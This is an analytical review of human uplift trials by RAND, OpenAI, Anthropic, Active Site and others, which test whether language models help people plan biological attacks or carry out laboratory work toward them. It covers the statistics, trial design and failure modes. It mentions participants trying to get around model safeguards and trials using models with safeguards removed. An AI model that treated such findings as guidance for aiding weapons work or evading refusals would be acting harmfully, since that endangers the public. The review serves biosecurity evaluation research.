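*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise that used language models available in summer 2023. Twelve teams of three people played attackers. The researchers wrote four scenarios and randomly assigned three teams to each. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed models. Teams had seven weeks to write an operational plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

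The researchers suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant experience in biology and someone with relevant experience of language models, so these were not teams of beginners. Every team received a two-page introduction to using an AI assistant.

Four specialists in biology and four in security graded each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), then met for two days to discuss their disagreements before giving final scores. The main outcome, viability, was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), which penalises a plan that is strong in only one respect. A team that scored 1.25 for biology and 4.5 for operations received 2.4, compared with 2.9 under an ordinary average.

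| Scenario | Internet only | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one (p = 0.64). The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher. A gain of 0.8 would be more than a fifth of the control teams' average score, so the trial could not exclude a useful amount of help. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that detecting a difference as small as 0.22 would take ten times as many teams.

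With only four control teams, one unusual team can noticeably affect the result. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario's premise, and it scored lowest of the four. Without that scenario, the teams with models would have scored 0.56 points below the internet-only teams instead of 0.22.

Mouton and colleagues conclude that models in 2023 could not usefully help plan a biological attack. They also write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The second statement fits the data better. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, similarly criticizes the report and its press release, which said that language models do not increase the risk of an attack. The study had tested only whether they improve a plan.

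The chat logs and interviews help explain the result. Model A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. Model B refused less often, but its users had to coax answers from it and then check them. One Model B team said it had got the information it needed, but its plan received the lowest score of the twelve. As in the Scale AI trial, people who were new to the subject could not easily tell whether the help was good.

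A member of one Model A team said that the model "just saves time" and that it offered nothing beyond the published literature. If that was generally true, a seven-week trial was badly suited to detecting the benefit, because the control teams had time to find the same papers and the graders scored the quality of the plans without considering how quickly the teams had produced them.

### The extra teams

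RAND added three teams to the third scenario and gave each access to a language model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest scores of all 15 teams. The third team was highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. It scored 5.24, the highest score.

Judging by the logs and the experienced team's own account, the model contributed little to the team's plan, so the plan's high score does not prove that skill in using models matters a great deal. Mouton and colleagues attribute the biological part of the plan mainly to diligent reading of academic papers, and found that the team had not relied on the model for its main tactics either. A lesser problem is that only four specialists graded the plan, and they did not take part in the discussion that lowered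 the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Lenient grading is not the whole explanation for the high score, since subtracting half a point would leave about 4.7, still far above the other five plans for that scenario.

The team may have been good at research. Since no similar team worked with the internet alone, its score cannot show how much the model helped. The two low-scoring teams also had no comparison team, and they lacked knowledge of both biology and models, so either gap could explain their results. The extra teams do show how much the choice of people matters. Their scores were four points apart, compared with a difference of 0.22 between teams with and without a model.

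### Five hours alone

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger and much shorter trial. Its participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone worked alone in a supervised session of up to five hours and answered five questions, each about a different stage of creating a biological threat.

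All participants received training in using language models. The training covered how to ask questions well and common mistakes, and gave participants time to try the models and ask the staff questions.

Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which participants had access to GPT-4. Access raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. It raised completeness, meaning whether answers included the necessary detail, by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively. OpenAI described this as at most a mild uplift, and none of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Participants with access to GPT-4 did not complete the tasks any faster.

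The experts' larger gain does not show that expertise helps people use a model, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students had the ordinary version and lost time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'.

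The students, however, had more experience with language models than the experts. Around half the students used them every day, but very few of the experts did. OpenAI found no link between previous use and accuracy, but noted that the numbers were small. Only 25 students had access to the model, so comparing the daily users among them with the rest could reliably detect only a gap of more than one standard deviation. Some people in the model arm never used the model, which may also have lowered the measured uplift.

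Raising the time limit in OpenAI's trial from five hours to ten would probably have changed little unless the researchers had also set harder questions or paid people for better answers. OpenAI lists the five-hour limit as a weakness because a real attacker would have longer, but 98 of the 100 participants finished, and the median time was just over three hours. Most stopped because they had answered the questions to their own satisfaction.

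The scoring may have hidden some progress. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in the same part of the answer, even correct ones. This is reasonable if the early step is essential, but as Walsh points out, it gives someone who made one early mistake about the same score as someone who knew nothing. There was also a floor effect on four of the five questions, where scores of 9 or 10 were so rare that OpenAI could learn nothing by comparing how many people in each arm reached them.

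### The argument over the significance test

OpenAI compared the two arms on five measures, for five questions, in two groups of people. With that many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, which for all 50 comparisons would lower it from 0.05 to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

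Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in a blog post that OpenAI had used the wrong test and that an unnecessary statistical correction had hidden a real effect. In his view, the correction is meant for researchers who look through many unrelated results without a clear hypothesis, whereas this trial had an obvious one, that access to the model makes people more accurate.

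This criticism is persuasive on the main point. A single test of overall accuracy would have answered the trial's question, and OpenAI itself wrote that missing a danger could be far worse than a false alarm. It is best to choose that test before seeing the data, as Marcus recommends for a larger follow-up.

Some of the supporting arguments are weaker. Marcus notes that on each of the five questions, more experts with the model than without it reached a score of 8, and compares this to five coins all landing heads, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the five results are not independent, because the same people answered every question. If the model arm happened to include a few unusually able biologists, they would have raised its results on all five.

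Marcus also notes that four of the 25 experts with the model reached the threshold on one question, compared with one of the 25 without it. The risk ratio is 4, but if the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the group with the model would happen about 17% of the time.

The trial therefore provides modest evidence that an unrestricted GPT-4 gave experts some help, and very little evidence about how much it would have helped a practised novice. The experts' gain of 0.88 is just under a tenth of the scoring range, close to the smallest gain that Gupta and colleagues would call material.

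### Two days with an unrestricted model

Anthropic's trials gave people more time than OpenAI's and asked for a complete plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

Anthropic gave participants 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a report published with the model. The control arm had basic internet resources, and the model arm also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Participants could use any software but got no guidance on how to use it. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

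Anthropic ran the trial with its own employees and with participants from the company Sepal. The Sepal participants scored an average of 24% without the model and 50% with it. The employees averaged 27% without it and 57% with it. In both groups, the average with the model was about 2.1 times the average without it. One employee scored 91%, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

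Anthropic's employees presumably knew Claude much better than most people do, but they gained only slightly more than the outsiders (30 points compared with 26). If skill at using the model made a large difference on this task, the gap would probably have been bigger. This evidence is weak because the groups were small and scores varied widely within them. The outsiders may also have been practised users, since companies like Sepal recruit people to help train and test AI models.

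For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used groups of 8 to 10 people, recruited through Sepal and a similar company, Mercor, and gave them up to two days. The results were:

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The ratio for Opus 4 is imprecise because the groups were so small. If the ± figures are standard deviations, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 3.7, and it would be wider if they are standard errors or confidence limits. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, but it considered Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 too close to that limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

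These ratios compare average marks, so they do not mean that a person with Opus 4 was 2.5 times as likely to succeed. Every participant in both arms made at least one critical error, so nobody produced a plan that would have worked.

A ratio of marks also depends on what earns points in the rubric. If Deloitte had added ten points for something that everyone got right, the averages would have been 35% and 73%, and the ratio would have fallen to 2.1 with no change in what anybody knew. When Deloitte did revise its rubric, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. The revision changed the result more than replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Sonnet 4 did.

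Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges that written trials are imperfect proxies for a real attack, which also requires hands-on skill, materials and persistence. It describes RAND's study as similar in design and attributes the different result to the improvement in models between 2023 and 2025. Better models probably explain much of the difference. But the designs were less alike than Anthropic suggests, because RAND's participants worked in teams, had models that refused many of their questions, and had several times as much time.

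In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They argue from examples of what models can do, whereas the earlier RAND study compared what people did with and without access to models. The two publications also cover different models.

### Later trials with trained biologists

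Anthropic has since run trials with people who know much more biology. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that when participants with PhD-level training wrote a laboratory protocol, they scored 1.97 times as high with the model as without it. This is lower than the 2.53 for Opus 4, but it does not mean that the newer model was less helpful, because the participants and task were different and people who score well on their own have less room to multiply their scores.

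In 2026, Anthropic ran two trials of Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the results, average scores in the protocol trial ranged from 0.27 in the control arm to 0.68 for people who used the model as an AI agent. Participants with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

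Skill at using models may matter less in written trials when the models are agentic. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models with tools such as search and code execution were increasingly able to design feasible laboratory protocols. That finding concerns the models' own abilities, not uplift. But when a model can write most of a protocol itself, a beginner may get nearly as good a document as an expert user would, though the beginner would still have trouble spotting its mistakes.

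### Whether longer trials found more uplift

The trials used different scales, so the table gives each change in average score as a share of the range between the lowest and highest possible scores.

| Trial | Time per person | Model | Safeguards | Change with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, students | 5 hours | GPT-4 | In place | +3% |
| OpenAI, experts | 5 hours | GPT-4 | Removed | +10% |
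| Anthropic, outsiders | 12 hours | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Removed | +26% |
| Anthropic, employees | 12 hours | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Removed | +30% |
| Anthropic, outsiders | Up to two days | Claude Opus 4 | Removed | +38% |
| RAND, mixed teams | Up to 80 hours | Two models from 2023 | In place | −3% |

Uplift rises with duration from five hours to two days, then disappears at 80 hours. Under the learning formula from earlier, however, the hypothetical beginner would obtain an average of 37% of the model's possible help over five hours of use, 45% over 12 hours and 75% over 80. If nothing else had differed, RAND's teams should have gained about twice as much as OpenAI's participants.

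The results correlate more closely with whether safeguards were in place than with how long the trial lasted. The two trials with safeguards found almost no change, while every trial without them found gains. The results also correlate with the age of the model, since all three gains above 10% came from models released in 2025. There are too few trials to tell how much each factor contributed.

Anthropic's results give some idea of the effect of better models, because its trials all lasted about two days. Under the revised rubric, the ratio was 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The groups were small, but the ratio rose this much among models released only a few months apart. The models in the RAND and Anthropic trials were nearly two years apart, so the difference in models could easily have hidden an effect of duration.

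Training does not explain the pattern either. OpenAI gave its participants a lesson and RAND gave its teams written guidance, while Anthropic gave no help with the tools and found the largest gains. But Anthropic's participants also had much stronger models and may have needed less help to use them, so the comparison does not show that training is useless.

The trials with longer time limits also set larger tasks. OpenAI asked five questions that took 20 to 30 minutes each, Anthropic asked for a plan covering the whole process of acquiring a weapon, and RAND asked for a plan of the attack itself as well. A person with 80 hours for a much larger task is not necessarily less rushed than a person with five hours for a small one. OpenAI lists the difference in duration among the possible reasons its conclusions differed from RAND's, along with the unrestricted model, the larger sample, the scoring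 and the use of individuals instead of teams.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, like RAND's, found no significant uplift on its main measure. However, that trial tested hands-on laboratory work rather than written planning.

### What randomising the time limit would show

None of these planning trials assigned time limits at random. To isolate the effect of time, researchers could give everyone the same task and the same model, then randomise both access to the model and the limit. Suppose the average scores were as follows:

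| Time limit | Internet only | Internet and model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| 80 hours | 40% | 70% | 30 points |

In this example, the longer time limit doubles the gain in percentage points but leaves the ratio at 1.75. A developer that set its uplift limit as a ratio would conclude that the short trial was adequate, while one that set it in points would conclude that the short trial missed half the effect. If the control arm instead reached 65% in 80 hours, the gain would shrink to 5 points.

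Such a trial would be expensive but possible. With 50 people in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of 15 points, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference between the gains at the two time limits. Participants could work up to 8,500 hours in total. At the $100 an hour that Walsh says OpenAI paid its experts, their pay alone could reach $850,000, although novices would cost less.

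Recording people's progress at intervals, as Zhang and colleagues did, is much cheaper than the randomised trial but can't fully replace it. Someone who expects to have 80 hours may spend the first five reading and have nothing to submit by the time a person with a five-hour limit would have finished a plan. Participants in the randomised trial would need to know their limit from the start. They would also need a reason to use the time, such as a bonus for better plans, because many of OpenAI's participants left two hours unused.

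Even this design would not separate the effect of practice with the model from the effect of time spent on the task, since people with 80 hours get more of both. Researchers could add a group that uses the model for 75 hours on unrelated, harmless work and then has five hours to write the plan. If that group did nearly as well as the 80-hour group, the short limit would matter mainly because it prevents people from learning to use the model. Developers could then keep their trials short and recruit practised users. If the extra practice made little difference, they would need longer trials even with practised users.

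## The eight-week laboratory trial of 2025 and other bench studies

Someone who writes a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public test of whether models help novices carry out lab work. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in a wet lab, where people handle real cells, liquids and instruments.

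All participants first learned to use models and then had eight weeks to work, so inexperience and short sessions should have affected this trial less than most. The trial still found no significant uplift on its main measure.

### How the trial worked

Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, but 84% scored in the bottom third of the scale on a survey of laboratory experience. They worked five days a week, and their 39 four-hour sessions add up to about four ordinary working weeks.

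Participants first spent four hours learning to write prompts, give a model documents and pictures, and deal with false answers. The exercises used generic examples instead of the trial's own tasks. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the model arm and 76 to the control arm.

The model arm could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, so participants had it for only about the last two weeks. The researchers blocked email and messaging in both arms and forbade all participants to study the tasks outside the sessions. The model arm could not use the trial's models between sessions.

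Participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The core sequence consisted of growing cells, joining DNA and producing a virus, which together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three.

Staff told participants the goal of each task, but participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The people who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

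### What the trial found

| Task | Control arm | Model arm | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Joining DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

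Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The core result depends on only nine people. If two more people in the model arm had succeeded, that arm would have been ahead, at 7.8%.

The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement; a two-sided test would have given a p-value of roughly 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 80% with models and 63% without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable than the main one because people already knew which arm they were in when they decided whether to keep coming.

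After seeing the data, the researchers also analysed all five tasks together because there were so few successes on the harder ones. This analysis assumes that models have a similar but not identical effect on each task, so the results for one task inform the estimates for the others. The estimated risk ratio for a typical task of this kind is 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Models therefore probably helped a little, and an average gain of more than about 2.6-fold is unlikely. The estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, even though the model arm completed it less often, because the analysis treats most of that shortfall as chance.

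The model arm led at 21 of the 22 steps of the last four tasks (all but the final step of joining DNA). That count overstates how consistent the lead was, because the steps are cumulative. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to persist. In a more suitable analysis of how far people got, the estimated probability that models helped was 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

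### The forecasts

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each arm would complete the core sequence. The ratios and differences in this table come from the median forecasts.

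| | Control arm | Model arm | Risk ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 points |

The virologists overestimated the novices most, but their forecasts imply a risk ratio of 1.3, the closest in the table to the pooled estimate of 1.42. They seem to have misjudged how hard the work is for a beginner more than how much a chatbot would help.

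The forecasts did worse on the percentage-point difference than on the risk ratio. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, which excludes every forecast difference. The interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every forecast ratio. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable an extra 15 in every 100 novices to complete the core sequence in the time allowed, but much weaker evidence that they did not double a small chance of success.

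Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median forecasts for repeat trials with newer models were 7% success in the model arm in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

### Did participants lack skill with the models?

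Some people in the model arm hardly used the models, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens (words or parts of words). Hong and colleagues report that 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask why a dish of cells looks unhealthy.

The introductory lesson had covered images, so being unaware of the feature can't be the whole explanation. The 40% figure may also be too high, because the researchers could not count images that people gave to Claude.

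In their conversations with the model, participants easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells. They had more trouble with joining DNA, which required the model to analyse genetic sequences and recommend particular materials. It often got these wrong. Hong and colleagues suspect that using models well takes more prompting skill than participants had at the start or learned in four hours, and suggest more frequent training in future trials. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, agrees in a post for METR (2026) that many participants may have been slow to learn. He adds that other developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful.

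The statistical evidence does not support this suspicion. In the model arm, people who used models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. The odds ratio for each standard deviation of extra use was 1.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73. For the number of images uploaded, the odds ratio was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52).

These results say little about skill, because a person can send a model hundreds of poor questions. They are not good evidence about the benefit of heavier use either, since people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help. Suppose that heavier use raises everyone's chance of success by 20 percentage points, and that most of the heavy users are people who find laboratory work hard:

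| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| People who find the work easy | 30 people, 70% succeed | 10 people, 90% succeed |
| People who find the work hard | 10 people, 40% succeed | 30 people, 60% succeed |
| Everyone | 62.5% succeed | 67.5% succeed |

A researcher who compared all light users with all heavy users would see a benefit of 5 points instead of 20, and with 80 people could not distinguish it from chance. The count of images has the same problem, because people whose cells are healthy have less need to photograph them.

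These tests were also limited to growing cells, the task for which even beginners got usable instructions. If skill with models mattered at all, it was more likely to matter in joining DNA, where only 12 people in the model arm succeeded.

The result for previous experience with models is stronger evidence against the researchers' suspicion. Participants reported their experience early in the trial, so later difficulties can't have influenced their answers. Each additional standard deviation of experience was associated with 1.35 times the odds of growing cells successfully in the control arm, but 0.78 times the odds in the model arm. At face value, experienced users gained less from having a model.

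The ratio of those two figures is 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 1.16. This is consistent with experience making no difference, but hard to reconcile with experienced users having a large advantage on this task. The measure of experience is crude, because participants described their own, and someone who has spent two years asking a chatbot to edit essays may be no better at asking it about cells. The lesson that everyone took may also have narrowed the gap between experienced and inexperienced users.

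Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants in the model arm came to think that the models helped them less, while those in the control arm became more convinced that models would have helped. Both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so general discouragement probably does not fully explain the change in the model arm.

Participants might have valued the models more if they had been steadily learning to get more from them, but they may also have been learning when not to trust a model, which is part of using one well. The work also changed, since participants could start on cells and DNA early but the RNA task opened only at the 23rd session. Self-reports are weak evidence in any case. METR's programmers, for example, wrongly thought that AI had sped them up.

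### Did they run out of time?

The researchers expected far more people to finish. They chose the size of the trial using success rates estimated from pilot work. This table compares those estimates with the results.

| Task | Expected, control arm | Expected, model arm | Actual, control arm | Actual, model arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Joining DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
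| Producing a virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| Core sequence | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The estimate for growing cells without a model was nearly right, but those for the other two tasks were far too high. Because of this floor effect, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

At the control arm's success rate of 6.6%, a trial would need roughly 430 people in each arm to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If more time raised that rate to 30%, about 150 per arm would be enough. This is a good argument for longer trials, which Hong and colleagues suggest along with larger pilot studies. Recruiting more people instead would be difficult, since the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR.

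Participants also had less time for some tasks than for others. They had at most 17 sessions, or 68 hours, for measuring RNA. They could not try to produce a virus until they had succeeded in growing cells. Half of the model arm had done this by about day 31, but half of the control arm took until about day 45 of the 53-day trial. The rest of the control arm therefore had at most about a week to try to produce a virus, if they reached that task at all.

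The model arm's two-week lead in reaching this halfway point is the best evidence that the deadline affected the results. The model arm also needed fewer attempts to grow cells, with a median of three compared with four in the control arm. If models mainly save time on this task, the difference in the share of people who can grow cells might be smaller in a longer trial, because the control arm would catch up. The difference in virus production might be larger, because more people would reach that task with time to finish it. The difference on the core sequence could therefore grow or shrink.

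How much extra time would help with joining DNA depends on whether participants could discover their mistakes. They could send samples for sequencing every day and got results within 24 hours, so they had better feedback than an attacker with only a written plan. Yet the median number of attempts among those who succeeded was only two. An extra month might have let many others correct a wrong choice, unless the model kept recommending it.

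### The wrong pieces of DNA

In the original analysis, participants seemed to fail at joining DNA mainly because of their bench work. Of the 60 people in the model arm who requested materials, 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that challenges this interpretation.

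Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, and the original analysis counted a request as correct if it included the right pieces. The new analysis used participants' notebooks to identify which pieces they had tried to join in their last attempt.

| Stage, model arm | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the model arm | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
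| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

About half of those who requested materials were therefore attempting something that could not have worked, however good their lab technique. Among the 29 with a workable approach, 41% succeeded, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. People can choose the pieces entirely on a computer, so a language model should have been most useful for that part of the task.

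Rodriguez and colleagues also examined the conversations and found that mid-2025 models frequently gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the most important mistakes and handled poor prompts much better. The researchers conclude that a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

The expected success rates support their explanation. The planners had assumed that models would help most with joining DNA, raising success by 27 percentage points, but success was slightly lower in the model arm. For growing cells, they had assumed a gain of 5 points, and the gain was almost 14. A lack of hands-on skill can't easily explain why models helped more than expected with growing cells, which depends heavily on sterile technique and judging cells by eye, and less than expected with joining DNA, which begins with analysis at a computer.

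The 41% figure probably overestimates how well the other participants would have done with better advice. Those who chose the right pieces may have been more careful or more able, and so better at the bench too. Classifying participants by their last attempt can also inflate the figure. Someone who started with the right pieces, failed through poor technique and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having chosen badly, while everyone who succeeded must have ended with a workable approach.

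As a rough upper estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model arm would have completed the task. That is 32%, compared with 18% in the control arm. Better advice on this one decision might therefore have turned the model arm's slight deficit into a substantial gain on the task, though not necessarily on the whole core sequence.

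### User skill, model error and hands-on skill

A wrong answer to a poor question can be the fault of both the user and the model. If a participant left out sequences that the model needed, a practised user might have got the right answer from the same model by including them. If the model was wrong even with full information, better prompting would not have helped much, although a practised user might have checked the answer or asked a second model.

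The finding about poor prompts suggests that user skill mattered with the older models and now matters less, at least for this step. A beginner with a 2026 model may get an answer that only a skilled user could have got in 2025. The trial would then underestimate both the uplift beginners get today and what skilled users could have achieved in 2025.

Researchers could separate the two explanations with a test that needs no laboratory and takes hours per attempt instead of weeks. They could ask people who are skilled with language models but new to biology to solve the problem of choosing DNA pieces, using the models from mid-2025. If most of them chose correctly, lack of skill with the models would explain many of the original failures.

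A lack of hands-on skill also limited the results. Of the 29 people with a workable approach, 17 still failed to join the DNA. Few people in either arm produced a virus, although many never got to try because they had not managed to grow cells. Bad advice from models can help explain why people with models did no better than the control arm, but it can't explain why only 14 of the 76 people in the control arm succeeded at joining DNA.

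Of the three explanations, model error has the most direct evidence on the DNA-joining task, and hands-on difficulty explains part of the low success in both arms. The evidence that participants' lack of skill with models reduced the uplift is more circumstantial. Experienced users did not gain more on growing cells, the one task where the researchers could test this explanation.

### How long hands-on skill takes to learn

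Researchers often call hands-on skill tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to write down or teach in words. If dangerous laboratory work requires a great deal of it, a model that communicates mainly through text may add little, however well people use it. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term combines skills that take very different amounts of time to learn:

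| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented | Years |

These are the judgements of SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not measurements. They think the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. They note that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition in engineering biology.

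The Active Site trial is a better test than those examples because its participants worked alone, whereas most students have teachers and classmates to correct them. Of the participants without a model, 78% learned to measure liquids accurately and 55% learned to grow cells, which supports the claim that a novice can learn basic skills within weeks. But only about one in 15 completed the core sequence, so a person who can learn each skill separately may still fail at a procedure that requires all of them.

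The table also helps explain why a trial's length matters more in a laboratory than in a written test. Participants in the Active Site trial had enough time to learn manual techniques, but perhaps not enough to become reliable at a long procedure or to recognise what had gone wrong. In a trial lasting a few days, participants would barely have learned the techniques, and the result would depend largely on how dexterous they already were.

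Models might speed up this learning, but participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach sterile technique or the appearance of healthy cells better than reading text. If so, an attacker would already have the best teaching material without a chatbot. Models that can use video to correct people as they work could change this.

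Professional researchers use AI heavily, but it seems to help them less in the laboratory than elsewhere, according to a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. These researchers already have the manual skills, so a lack of those skills can't be the only reason. Cells, for example, take time to grow no matter what advice a person has.

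### Smaller studies at the bench

The other public bench studies can't settle these questions. Hong and colleagues write that the earlier ones were rare and either were short or had ten or fewer participants.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported better results for novices. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, concludes that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM", as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This shows that success is possible, but to measure uplift researchers also need to know how many novices would succeed without a model. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the control arm grew cells.

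AISI also found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus with a model as with the internet alone. The institute tested feasibility in a real laboratory, but the figure measures only whether people could write the procedure. The finding is compatible with the Active Site result if models help people much more with instructions than with carrying them out. According to Transformer, the institute found models significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. This is a reason to expect larger gains in trials long enough for people to fail, ask what went wrong and try again.

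*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much shorter pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, a task that took about three days. Five had only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three people with the model succeeded, compared with one without it. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would happen about 26% of the time.

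Participants who failed could try once more. One more person with the model then succeeded, for a total of four out of five. The paper's figures for the control arm are inconsistent, with one success reported on each attempt but a total of three. The risk ratio therefore fell from 3 after the first attempt to either 2 or 1.3 after the second, depending on which total is correct. Either drop is consistent with the control arm catching up.

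Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by working with them on another prompt. This partly made up for the participants' inexperience with models, but it gave both arms assistance that a lone attacker would not have. The pilot is therefore a poor guide to how often unaided novices succeed.

Its observations of how people used the models are more useful than its success rates. In early tests, the researchers offered a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, but people found it distracting and went back to reading text. It also invented features of the equipment, repeatedly telling people to press a red button that did not exist. This problem seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to o1, though people then complained that its long answers slowed them down. The commentary *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) points out that such a confident mistake can waste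 hours in a laboratory and lead people to improvise unsafely. The trouble people had with the video and sound version is also a reason not to assume that the Active Site participants who never uploaded an image were missing much.

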